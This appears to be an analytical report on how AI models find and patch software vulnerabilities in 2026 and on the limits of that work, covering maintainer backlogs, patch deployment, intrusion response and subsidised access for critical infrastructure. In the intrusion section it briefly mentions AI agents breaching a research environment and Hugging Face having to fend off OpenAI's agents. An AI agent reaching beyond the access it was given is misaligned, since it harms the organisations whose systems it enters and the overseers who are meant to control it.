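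Better models also find more vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that increase could come from Mozilla searching harder the second time. In Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, one open-source maintainer said Patch the Planet had found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, in code that had been through a professional audit and countless AI audits.

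AI reduces the work of confirming findings, but it also creates some. During a company-wide security sprint in 2026, OpenAI had agents sort through suspected flaws in its own systems. *The defender's window is closing*, OpenAI's web page about the resulting "Defense Factory", reports that 37% of the findings were duplicates and that agents reproduced 19.5% on running software. The false-positive rate after that test was 0.81%. Findings that agents could not reproduce weren't necessarily wrong, since missing software or different settings prevented some tests from running.

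Models are worse at judging how serious a flaw is. Trail of Bits found that without guidance they tend to rate everything as critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of Project Glasswing flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that highly. A maintainer who trusted the model's ratings would treat many less serious flaws as urgent.

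AI can write patches quickly too. Agents wrote every patch in OpenAI's sprint, and the company rolled back only 0.53% of the fixes. Its scanning tool, Codex Security, can also write a test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* says an engineer still decides whether to apply the patch, and that the tool records that the proof is incomplete when it can't test the fix safely.

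### How many flaws defenders fixed

The table tracks flaws through four programmes. The Codex Security figures come from OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), and the Patch the Planet figures come from Trail of Bits. The May figures for Glasswing cover only open-source software. They come from Anthropic, except for the number of flaws patched, which was reported by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The later Glasswing figures come from Garrity.

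| Programme | Found | Confirmed | Patched | Installed by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Security, March to June 2026 | No total given | Not given | Over 70,000 marked fixed by people; over 500,000 judged fixed automatically | Not given |
| Patch the Planet, 72 codebases, to early November | 2,055 | 2,055 | 472 accepted by maintainers | Not given |
| OpenAI's sprint | No total given | 19.5% reproduced | 53 urgent or high-priority issues closed on day one; no total | Some accepted fixes not yet deployed |
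| Project Glasswing, to 22 May | 23,019 | 1,587 of the 1,752 checked | 97 of the 1,596 disclosed | Not given |
| Project Glasswing, after about five months | 26,153 | Not given | 202 or 421, depending on the source | Not given |

Codex Security's numbers are the largest but the hardest to interpret. The tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, but OpenAI didn't say how many findings it had produced, so readers can't work out what share got fixed. A finding marked as fixed may also still be open. OpenAI warns on the Defense Factory page that "accepted work and ticket movement do not prove a fix".

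The sprint involved more than 250 people and covered over 100 service areas. Closing 53 issues on the first day is impressive, but some may have been known already, because OpenAI started by gathering existing findings.

Patch the Planet has better figures. Maintainers had accepted 70% of the 679 patches the programme had written, and those accepted patches made up 23% of the fixes needed. The programme had not yet written patches for 67% of confirmed issues (1,376), so the main delay was in writing them. That is surprising for a programme with frontier models and professional engineers. Trail of Bits says the expensive part of security work comes after discovery and includes writing a patch that a maintainer will accept. Some of the issues still without a patch may be minor.

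Maintainers had patched a smaller share of Glasswing's flaws: as of May, about 6% of those disclosed to them, or 75 of 530 (14%) counting only the serious ones. Anthropic gave three reasons: many flaws were still within the 90 days that researchers customarily allow before publishing details, some maintainers had probably patched flaws without announcing it, and its reports were adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier said he thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details.

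By the time of Garrity's audit, the 90 days had run out for everything disclosed by 22 May. Anthropic's public ledger still listed only 202 of its 2,736 entries (about 7%) as fixed. It also listed 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, which would be about 15% of the entries. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but both counts are Anthropic's own.

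Most of the findings, 23,417 of them, had not reached the ledger. At the pace of the first five months, Anthropic would need more than three years to get through them. Many are probably minor, duplicated or wrong, and the pace could improve. But GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with cyber skills close to those of Mythos Preview, came out in August, so attackers could already use it to look for the same flaws. Maintainers had independently patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, which shows that other people find some of the same flaws.

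Companies that fix their own code seem to move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They did this with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, not Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave no severity ratings for these flaws, so they may have been easier to fix than Glasswing's. Still, for much of this work, having someone who can change the code probably matters more than having the most capable model.

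The broadest evidence is less encouraging about speed. Lbath and colleagues found that the time from report to fix had not changed noticeably in 2026, although disclosures had more than doubled. AI may have helped developers fix more flaws without fixing each one faster, which would still improve security. Public records leave out undisclosed flaws, including most of Anthropic's backlog.

### The last step

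OpenAI had trouble deploying patches even on its own systems. After the sprint's patches were merged into the code, follow-up checks found that some were not running on all of the company's machines. OpenAI did not say how large this gap was. An AI company with hundreds of people working on the problem can close it fairly quickly, but software that runs on thousands of customers' machines is much harder to update.

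AI may make patch installation slower for some customers. In May Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected the number of its own patches to keep growing. Customers can often install many patches in one update, so their work won't necessarily grow fivefold. But a hospital that checks each change before installing it will have more to check.

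Defenders avoid this step if they catch a flaw before users receive it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's researchers found five exploitable flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Google had introduced three of them only days before they were found and fixed, so they probably reached few users. Checking new code doesn't help with flaws already in old software, but it should slow the growth of the backlog.

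OpenAI found a Firefox flaw with GPT-5.5 during a safety evaluation, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin where researchers try to break into current versions of popular software. According to OpenAI, the patch led five of the six teams planning to attack Firefox to withdraw. It would have hindered criminals less, because they can attack people who haven't updated.

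Mozilla also acted quickly in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla began adding fixes soon after receiving the reports, but few software projects have the staff to respond that quickly.

For everyone else, Anthropic advised developers to make updates easier to install and advised network staff to spend less time testing them. It also recommended older measures, such as multi-factor authentication and detailed logs, which help even when a patch arrives late.

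### Detecting and stopping intrusions

A patch doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, so security teams also have to notice an intrusion, work out what is happening and stop it, often within minutes. AI can help most obviously with the large number of alerts from security software, many of them triggered by harmless activity.

OpenAI believes agents can also help with security investigations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. The company advises other organisations to start with read-only scans and alert reviews, then allow live triage and limited automatic actions, while keeping people in charge of high-impact decisions.

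That last piece of advice limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a team needs 20 minutes to assess an alert and another 30 to get permission to disconnect a server. If AI does the assessment in one minute, the response takes 31 minutes instead of 50. That is still slower than the 29 minutes criminals took on average to reach a second machine in 2025. The team could save the other 30 minutes by letting software disconnect the server automatically, but then a false alarm could shut down something important.

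The attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure is a real example of the same problem. Nearly all the delay came after the institute had detected the intrusion, so faster detection could have saved very little time. AI that helped the volunteers investigate remotely, or took the first steps for them, might have saved much more.

Defenders have had some success with AI. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI's agents in July. Neither case shows how the defenders would have done without AI. The bank's ordinary checks might have caught the transfer, and Hugging Face's staff might have contained the agents more slowly, or not at all.

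A fair test would put similar security teams through the same simulated intrusion, give AI to half of them, and time how long each team took to contain it. If some of the teams with AI used a frontier model and others used a cheaper one, the test would also show whether the frontier model helps more. The difference may be small for alert triage, which is mostly reading logs and comparing them with known patterns.

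### Maintainers with too many reports

Open-source maintainers are the clearest example of people who can't keep up with the security flaws AI finds. OpenAI cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects it studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year. Many maintainers are volunteers, and a company can now send them more reports in a week than they could check in a month.

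Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its disclosures. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Some reports are also wrong. Garrity cited Daniel Stenberg, of the file-transfer tool curl, who received five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false positives, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability.

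Patch the Planet tries to solve this by having Trail of Bits engineers review every security issue before a maintainer sees it. The engineers remove duplicates, correct the severity ratings and often write the patch. Each selected project gets an engineer for a week. In the first week, the maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, fixed all eight reported flaws within hours.

Other projects will need much longer. Across 72 codebases, 1,376 issues still need patches, an average of about 19 per project, and in many cases the engineer's week on the project ended well before now. One maintainer praised the findings and added, "It will take us a while to get through them all." Nearly all the comments on the programme's website are enthusiastic, but Trail of Bits chose which ones to print.

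Maintainers can cut the load somewhat themselves. Trail of Bits found that giving a project written guidance on what counts as a vulnerability and how serious it is greatly reduced false positives. It recommended files that tell AI models which of these documents to read. But the guidance only helps if the people sending the reports use it.

Money also helps, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source security. But credits pay for the use of a model, and a maintainer with a full-time job elsewhere may lack time more than computing power.

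### Old equipment and small operators

Some systems never get a patch. The manufacturer may have stopped supporting the machine or gone out of business, or the owner may be unable to switch it off long enough to update it. In its August open letter, OpenAI advised organisations in this position to apply and verify "compensating controls", other protections that make the flaw harder to reach. For example, a hospital could move an old scanner onto a separate network and block all connections except the ones it needs. AI can help plan this, but a person who knows the equipment has to make the change.

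Many hospitals and water utilities don't have that person. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that operators of critical infrastructure had long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defences. In the worked example, a utility that buys its software mostly does only the installing. Access to a frontier model would save little time on that step, but it could help staff find weak passwords or systems connected to the internet by mistake.

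OpenAI's main offer to such organisations is the $1 billion programme from September. OpenAI aims for defenders to use the subsidised access within six months, by about March 2027. It gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. It is also running a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information and helps thousands of US public bodies respond to attacks. The pilot combines access with training and hands-on help, which is probably more useful to a small utility than access alone.

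After attacks on US water systems earlier in the year, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help. It said teams used this support to develop patches and confirm fixes without interrupting water service. This is the closest OpenAI comes to showing that small operators can complete the whole process, but it did not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

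OpenAI also promised every verified US government body access to Daybreak Blue, the less permissive of its two vetted tiers, at half the normal price. On 23 September, it offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government, whose incident response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Ukraine planned to use the tools to automate security work in critical infrastructure.

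There is less evidence of uptake. In September, OpenAI said that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. The organisations included security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement, but OpenAI didn't say how many were hospitals, utilities or town councils. Representatives of utilities that together serve more than half of the US population had attended a meeting with the company that week, which shows interest but doesn't show that they were using Daybreak. OpenAI warns on its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* page that applying doesn't guarantee credits. At the start of November, it still advertised the $1 billion on the main Daybreak page but didn't say how much had been used.
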